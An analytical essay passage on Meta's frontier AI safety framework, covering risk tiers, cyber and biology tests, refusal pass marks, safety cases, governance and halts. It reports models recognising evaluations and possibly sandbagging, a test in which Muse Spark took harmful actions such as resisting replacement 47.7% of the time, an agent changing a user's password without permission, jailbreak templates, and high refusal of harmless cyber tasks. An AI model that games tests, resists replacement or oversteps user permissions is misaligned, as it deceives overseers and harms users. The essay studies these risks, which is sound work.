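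After listing an outcome, Meta has to decide how much a model must contribute to it. The standards "uniquely enable" (the model is an essential factor) and "substantially contribute" (the model is a material factor) differ most when more than one company has a dangerous model.

Suppose that companies A and B have equally dangerous models, and that an attacker with access to either has a 10% chance of carrying out a threat scenario, compared with 1% without them. If only one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use the other's, and the chance stays at 10%. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so Meta's 2025 rule would not have required either company to stop, even though the two models together make the attack ten times as likely. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone.

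The result also depends on who releases first. While both models are private, each company could compare its own with publicly available tools and find that releasing it would uniquely enable the attack. Once A has released its model, B's is no longer essential to the attack. The rule is therefore stricter for the first company to reach a dangerous capability than for the companies that follow.

"Substantially contribute" avoids this problem. If the attacker uses A's model, that model is a material factor in the attack even if B's would have worked just as well. But Meta does not say how much help counts as material under this looser standard. A search engine or a good textbook could also be a material factor in an attack, so someone has to judge when a model's help goes beyond ordinary usefulness.

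Version 2 still applies the stricter standard when deployment would make a model critical. In the example, deployment would not make either A's or B's model critical. Both would be in the high tier, where Meta must withhold release until its mitigations work but may keep developing the model.

Meta's own results show how this could happen. Meta tested Muse Spark on the obstacles it thinks matter most to a real attacker and compared its scores with those of three unnamed open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them matched Muse Spark on the operational side of an attack (both scored 92.0), did better on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0) and did worse on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7). Someone applying the "uniquely enable" standard could argue that Muse Spark was not essential to a biological attack, because a model with similar abilities was already available.

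Meta has tried to stop the baseline from moving in this way, but only in part of the framework. In 2025, Meta counted an outcome as net new if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", a category that grows whenever someone publishes a better model. In 2026, Meta changed the comparison to what people can do without general-purpose AI, so an existing dangerous model no longer makes the next one look harmless. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group can use existing AI models.

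The uplift a study finds can depend on its baseline. If 5% of novices can complete a task with textbooks and the internet, 20% with existing AI models, and 22% with a new model, then the new model adds 17 percentage points to what people could do without AI but only two to what they can do now. A series of releases, each adding two points, could greatly increase the danger without any single study finding much uplift.

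### The missing step

Meta wrote in 2025 that if tests showed a model did not uniquely enable the essential step in a threat scenario, then "we know that our model cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome", because a barrier remained.

The reasoning is sound if nobody can get past the barrier by other means. Even a perfect weapon design is no use to a group that cannot obtain a vital ingredient. But a model can also fail to uniquely enable a step because attackers can already complete it with their own skills, a hired expert, or another model. The step is then no barrier, and the model's help with the rest of the attack may be decisive.

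Suppose an attack has three steps, and a group has a 10% chance of completing each of the first two and a 50% chance of completing the third. Its overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A model that raises each of the first two chances to 80% but leaves the third unchanged increases the overall chance to 32%, 64 times as high. If Meta's scenario had covered only the third step, the test would have shown no contribution from the model.

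Meta dropped this inference in version 2 and now tries to measure the whole route. But its screening tests still work similarly. If a model lacks certain basic abilities, Meta concludes that it cannot contribute much to a catastrophe and stops testing it.

### From a hacking score to a tier

The cyber tests are the clearest example of how a score becomes a tier. They begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a vulnerable system to find hidden text. Each challenge has one target, few defences and a solution of a few steps, and the model gets no hints. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it scores below 75% "pass@10" in every category of challenge. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until after testing it on more realistic challenges.

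Pass@10 is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

If a model succeeds on 13% of attempts (*p* = 0.13), the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.87^10, or about 0.25. It can therefore score about 75% when one success in ten attempts counts as a pass. This is a sensible way to measure a threat from hackers, who can usually try again.

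The formula applies to one challenge at a time, and an average over many can hide large differences between them. On Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, Muse Spark succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts. If its chance of success had been 65.4% on every challenge, it would almost certainly have solved each one within ten attempts. Its pass@10 was 79.0%, so it must have solved some challenges nearly every time and others almost never.

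The rule is also sensitive to individual challenges when a category is small. Cybench has only two challenges in the category for exploiting flaws in compiled programs. A model that always solved one within ten attempts and solved the other half the time would score 75% in that category and trigger the next stage. This sensitivity is reasonable for a screening test because a false alarm only leads to more testing, whereas a miss ends the investigation.

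Meta's escalation list contains a mistake that nobody appears to have noticed. Item 1 sends a model to the realistic challenges if it scores *below* the threshold, which, read literally, means testing the weak models and letting the strong ones through. Item 2 gives a provisional high rating to models that meet the threshold, and item 3 excuses models that do not meet it from realistic testing. Item 1 must be a drafting error, because the text before the list agrees with the other two items, and so does Meta's practice. In July 2026, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had gone on to the harder tests because it scored 97.0% on Cybench.

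In the realistic challenges, a model might have to enter a defended corporate network, gain wider privileges, move between machines and reach a target without being detected. Or it might have to find and exploit a serious flaw in widely used software. Meta says a high rating requires "reliable and consistent success", but its examples require much less. In one, a model completes a single network challenge once in ten attempts without setting off an alert.

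Muse Spark 1.1 fell between these two standards. It completed one of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, and did so once in 20 attempts. A random ten of those attempts would include the success half the time, so the model had only an even chance of meeting Meta's example, even ignoring the matter of alerts. A 5% success rate is also not reliable. The model reproduced 59.0% of a large set of known software vulnerabilities, but turned only five of 869 into working exploits within two hours. OpenAI reported 216 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta said it could not rule out the high tier and adopted that rating as a precaution.

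None of these scores can put a model in the critical tier, because the cyber procedure has no test for that tier. For loss of control, Meta uses further threat modelling and safety cases to choose between high and critical. For chemical and biological risks, it defines critical partly as the ability to contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, for example if someone stole the weights. An outsider can see roughly what puts a model in the high tier, but not how much more dangerous it would have to be for Meta to call it critical.

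The reference to theft makes the boundary harder to find. A stolen model could help a terrorist at least as much as the same model accessed through a chatbot, since the thief could remove its trained refusals. Read literally, the definition would make almost any model rated high for biological risk critical. Meta rated Muse Spark high, so it presumably considered theft unlikely. But then the tier depends partly on Meta's security, although Meta says its tiers measure risk before mitigations.

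### What people can do with a model's help

An uplift trial is a better measure of the real danger than a written test because it measures what people achieve. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

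If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent about four people and five. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the result is compatible with AI hindering novices, making no difference, or nearly doubling their success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

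The trial is evidence against a very large effect on novices, but only for the models it used, which dated from mid-2025. Studies like this take months to run and analyse, while Meta introduced Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Wonder between April and October 2026. If a company waited for a conclusive trial before placing a model in a tier, it would usually have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. Meta's choice of control group would require an even larger trial, because the expected difference would be smaller if the control group also had AI models.

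### How Meta has rated its models

Meta has relied mainly on test scores and expert judgement instead. In April 2026, it rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before mitigations, and moderate or lower afterwards. It rated the model moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* also rates that variant moderate or lower in all three fields after mitigations.

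Muse Wonder, a model for AI agents that carry out long tasks for users, followed in October. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that, without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model belonged in the high tier for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every field.

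| Model | Chemical and biological, before mitigations | Cybersecurity, before mitigations | Loss of control, before mitigations | All three fields, after mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | High | High, as a precaution | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | High not ruled out | Not given by Pogorelec | Not given by Pogorelec | Moderate or lower |

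The missing cyber rating matters because Muse Spark 1.1 had already reached the high tier three months earlier. If Meta put the newer model, Muse Wonder, in a lower tier before safeguards, it would need to explain why. If it put Muse Wonder in the high tier too, the final rating depends on how well the safeguards work. Pogorelec's report does not make clear which tier Meta chose before safeguards.

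Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, evaluated the original Muse Spark in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that the model could do competent reconnaissance and sometimes gain initial access, but could not complete a full attack. Irregular considered this consistent with Meta's rating, though its view is not fully independent because it also developed some of the tests that Meta uses.

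Results can differ even when testers use the same tests. Irregular reported that Muse Spark solved four of the six hardest short challenges at least once. Figures Meta published in July imply that the model solved two of six in up to 20 attempts. The testers may have allowed different numbers of attempts or given the model different tools. A company whose testing draws out less of its model's ability may place the model in a lower tier.

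By early December 2026, no outside cyber results for Muse Wonder had come to light, so its low cyber rating has no known support outside Meta for now. Meta said in October that a full report with further safety evaluations would be available soon. That report had not come to light either, though Meta may have published it without attracting notice.

### Models that recognise a test

These ratings all assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in use. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly.

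A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the results. The model might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or deliberately do badly in a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta found that awareness had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Muse Spark expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The rate was close to zero in the tests of dangerous capabilities.

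These findings are reassuring about the chemical, biological and cyber ratings, but less so about loss of control, where the rating also depends on how a model tends to behave. Meta could count only the suspicions the model expressed, and it acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole evaluation look credible, a possibility that behavioural tests alone cannot exclude.

One of the conduct tests places a model in situations where harmful actions, such as resisting its own replacement, would serve its goals. In its framework of 7 April, Meta gave a harmful-action rate of at most 50% as an example of an acceptable result. Muse Spark, which Meta announced the next day, scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The published documents don't show whether Meta chose the limit before or after it saw the result.

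By July, Muse Spark 1.1's rate had fallen to 1.1%. Over the same period, the model's score on a test of situational awareness, or how well it understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The rate could have fallen because the model behaves better or because it has become better at spotting tests, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### When a company cannot rule out danger

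Meta used different degrees of certainty for the same chemical and biological rating. In different parts of its April report, Meta wrote that Muse Spark likely reached the high tier, that the model had demonstrated the relevant capabilities, and that Meta could not rule those capabilities out. The last claim is by far the weakest because it describes the limits of the evidence as well as the model.

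The advantage of "cannot rule out" as a trigger for precautions is that uncertainty leads to more safeguards, because the company must show that a capability is absent. If the company instead required proof of danger, that proof might come only after an attack, and it could release one risky model after another while its researchers debated the evidence. The "cannot rule out" standard also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since a vague result leaves the model in the higher tier.

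A model's tier depends on the tests as much as on the model. A company could move an unchanged model from the high tier to moderate by designing a more precise test. A worse test could have the same effect if it were so hard or so poorly run that the model failed for reasons unrelated to its real abilities.

The number of attempts alone can greatly affect whether a model ever succeeds. The original Muse Spark failed all 20 attempts at each of the ten attack scenarios described above. But a model with a 2% chance of completing a scenario on any one attempt would still fail all 20 about 67% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts with that model would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real attackers may have fewer chances, because failed attempts can alert the defenders, but 20 failures are weak evidence that an attack is impossible.

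Applying the trigger to the high tier was a relatively small burden for Meta, which could add refusals and monitoring and then release the model. A critical rating could be a far greater burden. OpenAI nevertheless used the same words about critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Meta's version 2 similarly extends the critical tier to novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". None of the Muse ratings relied on this clause. A company that did invoke it would have a strong incentive to find a test that ruled the danger out, and only the quality of that test would show whether the model was safe or the company had stopped looking for the danger.

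## Who judges that a risk cannot be mitigated, and by what standard

Under Meta's 2025 rule, a dangerous capability was not enough for an indefinite halt. Someone also had to conclude that the risk "cannot be mitigated", which could mean any of three things:

- No known measure would reduce the risk enough, whatever it cost.
- A measure would work, but it would be too expensive or make the model much less useful.
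- A measure would work for some forms of release, but not for the one the company has planned.

Meta's wording of the condition varies. In one passage the risk "cannot be mitigated", in another it "cannot be further mitigated", and in the table of tiers it cannot be mitigated "in the proposed deployment context". Only the table's wording points to one of the three meanings, the one about the planned release. Meta did not say whether cost could make a risk impossible to mitigate.

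### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company has a model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon. The company first keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send it requests through an interface. It can train the model to refuse, filter its answers, watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them. If these measures reduce the risk enough, the company can say it has mitigated the risk.

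Suppose a company controls a model's risk by offering it only through an interface with filters and monitoring, and then plans to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. If no known safeguard survives this, the risk cannot be mitigated for the planned release, although the model has not changed. Someone who takes "cannot be mitigated" to mean that no measure works under any circumstances would disagree, because offering the model only through the interface does work.

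Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* reports that Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, said Muse Spark had triggered some high-risk areas early in training, particularly biological risk. He argued that keeping the model inside Meta's own products allowed the company to apply safeguards that would not exist once the weights were public. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also postponed, until a future deployment required it, a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapon. Meta's finding that it had reduced the risk to moderate or lower therefore applies only to the product it released. Muse Wonder, which Pogorelec says is available through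 a developer interface, needs a separate finding.

Judging a risk by the planned release makes sense because the release determines who can do what with the model, but it also gives the company a way to avoid a halt. If the weights are too dangerous to publish, the company can plan to offer access through an interface instead, and if the interface is too dangerous, it can plan to admit only a few vetted customers. Each change makes the public safer but lets the company keep building the model. The company would have to stop only if none of the releases it was willing to consider could be made safe enough.

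The standard has to consider loss of usefulness, because almost any risk of misuse has some remedy if that loss is ignored. A company could, for example, make its model refuse every question about biology. Meta's cyber safeguards give an idea of how large the loss can be. Muse Spark by itself refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the faster version of the Meta AI product built on it refused 30.3%. For harmless agentic cyber tasks, the refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 34.7%.

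A company that ignored cost would therefore hardly ever conclude that a misuse risk could not be mitigated. One that considered cost would reach that conclusion more often, but it would also have a reason to call a cheaper and weaker safeguard adequate. In 2025, Meta said it would weigh risks against benefits for models below the critical tier. In 2026, it described this weighing without limiting it to any tier, and said it wanted mitigations that did not eliminate the benefits it hoped to deliver.

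### The circle in the 2025 rule

In Meta's 2025 table, a model was critical only if its risk could not be mitigated, and only Meta could make that judgement. This was a flaw, because Meta had to declare its own safeguards inadequate before the rule could require it to stop.

It is also hard to establish that no mitigation will work. A company can always try another filter or another round of training and honestly believe that the next attempt will succeed. Meta's temporary pause reduced this problem, because development was supposed to stop while the company investigated, so a long search would have prolonged the halt. But Meta itself decided whether a model appeared dangerous enough to start the pause and whether the mitigations it found were adequate to end it.

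As with dangerous capabilities, the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a new filter blocks most dangerous requests in tests, but nobody knows how it will perform against skilled attackers. The company can continue if its policy requires a halt only after it finds that the risk cannot be mitigated, but it has to stop if the policy requires it to show that the filter works before continuing.

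Version 2 moves towards the stricter rule. Meta now assigns tiers by testing the model without safeguards, and the detailed text allows work on a critical model to continue only after Meta has validated the model's safeguards. The definition of the critical tier no longer mentions mitigation for models that could contribute to a catastrophe during their continued development, which removes the circularity from that part of the definition.

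For deployment, Meta still treats a model as critical if it would be essential to a threat scenario and the company cannot mitigate the risk for the planned release. Meta describes its tiers as measuring risk before mitigation, but to apply the second condition it must first decide how well mitigations would work.

If Meta expected to find adequate safeguards for a model, the model would fall into the high tier, where development may continue. Otherwise, it would be critical and the limits on development would apply. Meta could therefore continue a training run because it was optimistic about safeguards that do not exist yet.

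Even where Meta's definition is no longer circular, a similar problem arises when a model is ready to leave the tier, because the officers who assign the tier also decide whether the safeguards have passed.

### A pass mark for refusals

Meta says that before it releases a model above the moderate tier to outside users, it needs "defensible evidence" of reliable refusal. The evidence must cover the relevant threat scenarios and typical attacks, often called jailbreaks, which word or disguise a request to get past the refusals. Meta's example for biology uses BioTIER, a set of 501 requests for information that could help someone develop or spread a dangerous organism. The model should refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time under attack.

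A model that refused the minimum 80% of the 501 requests could still answer about 100 of them without any attack. Meta AI refused 98.0%, all but about ten. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 95%, GPT-5.4 about 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%, so the last two would have failed Meta's test. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product with all the safeguards but reached the other models through developer interfaces, without any extra protections their makers add to their apps.

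A pass mark also means little unless readers know which questions the company asked. On 63 virology questions that biosecurity specialists said a model should refuse, Meta AI refused 86.7% and GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%. A developer could come close to the pass mark on one benchmark and fail badly on another that covers much of the same danger.

The 40% figure looks weaker once an attacker can try more than one method. If three attacks are independent and the model refuses each 40% of the time, the chance that all three fail is:

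0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The attacker would get an answer 93.6% of the time. The chance that five such attacks all failed would be about 1%.

This calculation leaves out several things. The attacks may not be independent, because a request that fails with one may also fail with the others. If the model always refused the same 40% of requests whichever attack someone used, all three attacks would fail together 40% of the time. An answer may also be wrong or too vague to use, and a real plot would need many good answers. Monitoring might detect the attacker before they get enough of them. But an attacker can retry a failed method or invent a new one, and 40% is only a minimum.

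Meta's wording adds to the uncertainty. Meta asks for 40% safe responses "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set, which could mean 40% against each attack, 40% on average across the attacks, or 40% of requests handled safely under every attack. The last meaning would be much stricter. With three independent attacks, the model would have to respond safely to each about 74% of the time to reach 40%. The Muse Spark report gives results for each attack and an average, which suggests that Meta did not intend the strictest meaning.

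None of the four systems Meta tested on BioTIER came close to failing the 40% standard. The lowest refusal rate across the four systems and five attacks was 56.4%. The attacks also seem to have been weak. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 75% and 60% of the requests without an attack. If every attack had made both models refuse less often, at least ten of the 20 refusal rates under attack would have been about 75% or lower. Only four were, so some of the attacks must have made at least one of the models refuse more often.

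All five attacks were fixed templates, such as hiding a request in a poem or an encyclopedia article. Meta says in its framework that it considers competent attackers who use the best available techniques against a model behind an interface. Such attackers would adapt to the model's replies, and Meta says it plans to investigate adaptive tests for biology. In a separate test on a wider range of prohibited content, attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That result is a reason not to rely on fixed attacks alone, though it doesn't show that the model's biological safeguards would fail.

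Meta does not claim that refusals are sufficient, and it also uses monitoring and measures to deter persistent misuse. It withholds the details so that attackers cannot exploit them. Meta may raise the pass mark for more capable models, but it gives no higher figure for the critical tier. Refusals would also offer no protection against someone who stole the model's weights, or against a model that causes harm during training. Meta therefore cannot use a pass mark for refusals to decide whether it is safe to continue developing a critical model.

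### Safety cases

A safety case sets a stricter standard because the developer must explain why its evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note the method's history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

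For the biology model offered through an interface, a developer might have to defend four claims:

1. The model refuses dangerous requests, even from skilled attackers.
2. Monitoring catches people who keep trying before they get enough help.
3. Thieves cannot obtain the weights.
4. The help that still gets through does not raise the chance of a catastrophe above a stated limit.

A refusal rate is evidence for only the first claim. A reviewer could accept Meta AI's 98.0% refusal rate and still reject the case because nobody had tested the monitoring. If the company then decided to publish the weights, it would need a new case, because the third claim would no longer make sense and most of the evidence for the others would be irrelevant.

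A safety case does not guarantee a sound judgement. The developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence, and a tidy argument can omit the most important failure. Reviewers also have to be willing to reject the case. Version 2 of Meta's framework uses safety cases mainly for loss of control.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a wider role for structured safety documentation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying it should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so the requirement would apply long before release, when a development halt could still prevent the model from becoming more dangerous.

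OpenAI did not promise full safety cases immediately. It described that level as an aspiration for the documents and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new complexity. When OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases, it did not say that they had reached that standard.

The review process may matter as much as the document. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, describes the process in the September proposal. A member of another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI said it was putting the recommendations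 into practice internally.

Giving several people a veto makes a halt more likely whether or not one is needed. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and their judgements are independent, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, they will block about 27% of sound cases. In practice, the reviewers would read the same document and work for the same company, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. The dissenting report is useful because it could give them information the training team overlooked or left out.

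### Who decides at Meta

In 2025, Meta said that a "leadership team" would approve releases and that senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift. It named no position that outsiders could hold responsible. In version 2, it made the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible. They assign a model's tier, and they were the key decision-makers for Muse Spark, working with Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

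The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, is responsible for the director's resources, and must approve deployment. In one passage, Meta says the Chief AI Officer "or" the director will decide whether to approve a model, but it does not say the director can block a release the Chief AI Officer wants. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, is also in charge of building the models. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, he concentrates on developing them while another executive handles products.

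Staff who think Meta has broken the framework will be able to report it confidentially or anonymously, under a protocol that Meta was still developing in April. Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But their reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the director, as well as the internal governance function, so the two officers would receive any complaint that they had put a model in the wrong tier. The governance function could provide some independence. It reviews Meta's risk management and, according to the framework, has enough access to do so, but Meta does not say that the function can change a tier or stop a model. Meta's board oversees compliance generally and has no stated role in either decision.

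The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not appear in this chain of decisions, but he can evidently influence a release. The Indian Express cites three unnamed people who said he declared Meta's Muse agent ready in August 2026 despite the risks, because he feared losing ground to a startup. Two of them said Wang and the head of AI products knew of safety problems, including a test in which the agent changed a user's password without permission. Meta disputed that competition had prompted the decision and said it had already delayed the agent for several months to get it right. The decision concerned a product's everyday safety, not whether a model belonged in the critical tier. But if the account is accurate, the two named officers might not have the final say on a tier decision that threatened a major launch either.

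### Who decides elsewhere

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group may review its safety determinations and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is above OpenAI's management and can intervene, but the word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions it will examine.

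Anthropic's policy of October 2024 left decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to deploy a model that raised questions under the policy, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approved the company's response to dangerous capabilities. Both companies have since revised their policies and may have changed who decides.

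METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies in an early edition and found that all three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's board committee is an example of such oversight. None of the arrangements described here gives anyone outside the company the power to keep a model in a critical tier.

### The conflict of interest

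The case against letting a company judge its own safeguards rests on five premises:

1. A halt would cost the company a great deal.
2. The people who make the judgement share in that cost.
3. The evidence often supports more than one answer.
4. People with a stake in an uncertain question tend to favour the answer that suits them.
5. Nobody without a stake can overrule them.

If all five are true, the company will call fewer risks impossible to mitigate than an impartial judge would with the same evidence, even if everyone there is honest.

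A halt would clearly hurt the company, and probably also the people who decide on it. Meta's Chief AI Officer would have to stop work on his own models, and The Indian Express reports that Meta recruited top researchers with nine-figure pay packages. A halt could damage these employees' careers and reduce the value of any shares they hold, though they would also suffer if a model they released caused a disaster.

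The evidence leaves room for disagreement. When Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help with the hardest parts of a chemical or biological attack, its experts disagreed about how to design and score the tests and what level of performance would make an attack possible. They disagreed so much about which errors should count as critical failures that Meta left those failures out of its reported scores.

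There is less direct evidence that a stake in the outcome changes how companies rate their models. The account of the Muse agent suggests that competition can influence a launch, and Anthropic has admitted that its old rule gave it a reason not to declare a higher threshold. But Meta and OpenAI have both acted against their immediate commercial interests. Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk and kept its weights private, and OpenAI declared Astra critical. These decisions show that a company can make an unwelcome finding. They are weaker evidence that it would do so if the finding meant an indefinite halt, because both companies released their models with safeguards.

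The last premise is true of Meta's framework, which gives no one outside the company the power to overrule it. A regulator might have that power by law, but it would not come from Meta's policy.

### Replies to the objection

Companies probably know their models best, which is a reason for them to supply and explain the evidence, as expert witnesses do in court, but not necessarily to make the final decision. They have the training records, versions of the models without safeguards, and staff who have watched the models fail. An outsider might misread a test or miss a weakness that an engineer would recognise.

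Speed is a better reason to keep some decisions inside the company. If a model behaves dangerously during training, staff may have to stop the run within minutes, before an outside committee could meet. Restarting is less urgent, because the danger usually does not increase while the model is off. A company could therefore allow any of several employees to stop a run but require independent approval to resume it. OpenAI's September proposal includes part of this. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, and senior reviewers would have to approve the safety case before a run continued.

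Companies also need to keep some evidence secret. A full account of how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make one, and rivals could learn from details of the training. Yet Meta already shares dangerous material with some outsiders, and it says in its framework that assessing some catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials. It developed its tests of chemical and biological attacks with Faculty, an outside company, and specialist consultants, and ran the tests on isolated computers that only authorised people could use. Meta could give a small number of outside judges access under similar conditions.

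Zuckerberg has argued more broadly that companies have good reasons to be careful without anyone else deciding for them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he argued companies would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm. He also expects careless developers to fall behind because users will reject AI systems that do not act as users intend.

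These incentives should work fairly well for harms that users notice and courts can trace. A company whose agent changes people's passwords, for example, will lose customers. The incentives are much weaker for a catastrophe, because the victims may never have used the product and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The Indian Express puts Meta's value at more than $1.5 trillion. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion loss, the expected harm would be $20 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion could expect to lose at most $15 billion, even if courts took everything it had. The company would still have a strong reason to be careful, but a weaker one than society has.

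### Giving someone else a veto

An independent board committee would be the easiest change to make. A board already has authority over the company's executives, can see confidential information, and can meet quickly. The Director of Alignment and Risk could report to the committee instead of to the Chief AI Officer, and staff could take their complaints there too. The committee's independence would depend on who could remove its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who blocked an important model could lose their seats. A committee of a non-profit board, such as OpenAI's, may have more freedom to put safety ahead of revenue, though it still depends on the company for information.

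An outside panel with a veto could be more independent if the company did not choose its members alone or control their pay. The panel would need a deadline for decisions and access to the model without mitigations, the test results and any dissenting reports. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta's AI division already worked with independent experts and critics, but advisers cannot stop anything if the company can ignore them. A veto would have to be part of a contract or the company's constitution. Otherwise, Meta could remove it in the next version of its framework, as it removed "Stop".

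A panel's members might take much of the blame for a catastrophe while losing nothing from an unnecessary delay, which could make them too cautious. One remedy would be to require them to publish their reasons, as far as security allows, and to review each refusal after a fixed period. They would also need a stated level of acceptable risk, because without one they would be replacing the company's discretion with their own.

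A veto's effect depends on the rest of the policy. In the earlier invented example, someone had a 0.6 chance of correctly judging that mitigations were inadequate, and the policy averted the harm in 13.4% of cases. If an outside panel raised that chance to 0.8, the policy would avert the harm in 17.9% of cases. The gain could be smaller if the company shared less information with people who might stop it, or larger if the panel also made the company more likely to obey.

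A regulator could bind a company that has not agreed to the arrangement, which neither a committee nor a panel can do. It could also apply one standard to every developer, so a careful company would not face a stricter judge than its rivals. But it would need specialists whom AI companies can afford to pay far more, and it might be slow or open to political pressure. A common standard would not settle who applies it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's December proposal, says OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the threshold or specified what a developer would have to do to pass.

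The most useful first step for Meta would be to have someone other than the person who builds the models decide whether their safeguards are adequate. A board committee could take over that decision immediately, and an outside panel could confirm it before work resumed on a critical model. Meta could still stop work at any time without outside approval.

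## What a halt stops, and the halts of 2026

Whoever calls a halt also has to decide which work stops. In 2026, companies used "pause" to mean stopping anything from a few kinds of test to nearly all work on their best models. Each kind of halt leaves some dangers in place.

| Kind of halt | What the company stops | What can still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Use by outside customers | Staff use, testing, further training, theft of the weights |
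| Limit on internal deployment | Everyday use by staff | Testing, further training, theft |
| Pause in one kind of training | One way of making the model more capable | Use and testing of the existing model, other training, theft |
| Stop to all work on a model | Training, testing and use | Theft of the stored weights, or another team building a similar model |
| Abandoned release | Plans to offer a particular version to customers | Staff use, testing, theft, and use of the model to build its successor |

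A release hold is enough if the only danger is misuse by customers. But models inside the company may be less safe than the ones customers eventually use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October, points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Abandoning a release leaves the same dangers inside the company as holding it back does.

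Theft remains possible as long as the weights exist. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described its Mythos model as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company said it had cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. A complete stop makes it easier to cut access because fewer people need the model.

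If a company halts work on one model but keeps the same data and training methods, another team may soon produce a model with the same abilities without breaking the halt. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the halt to every model it expected to meet the threshold.

### Harm before release

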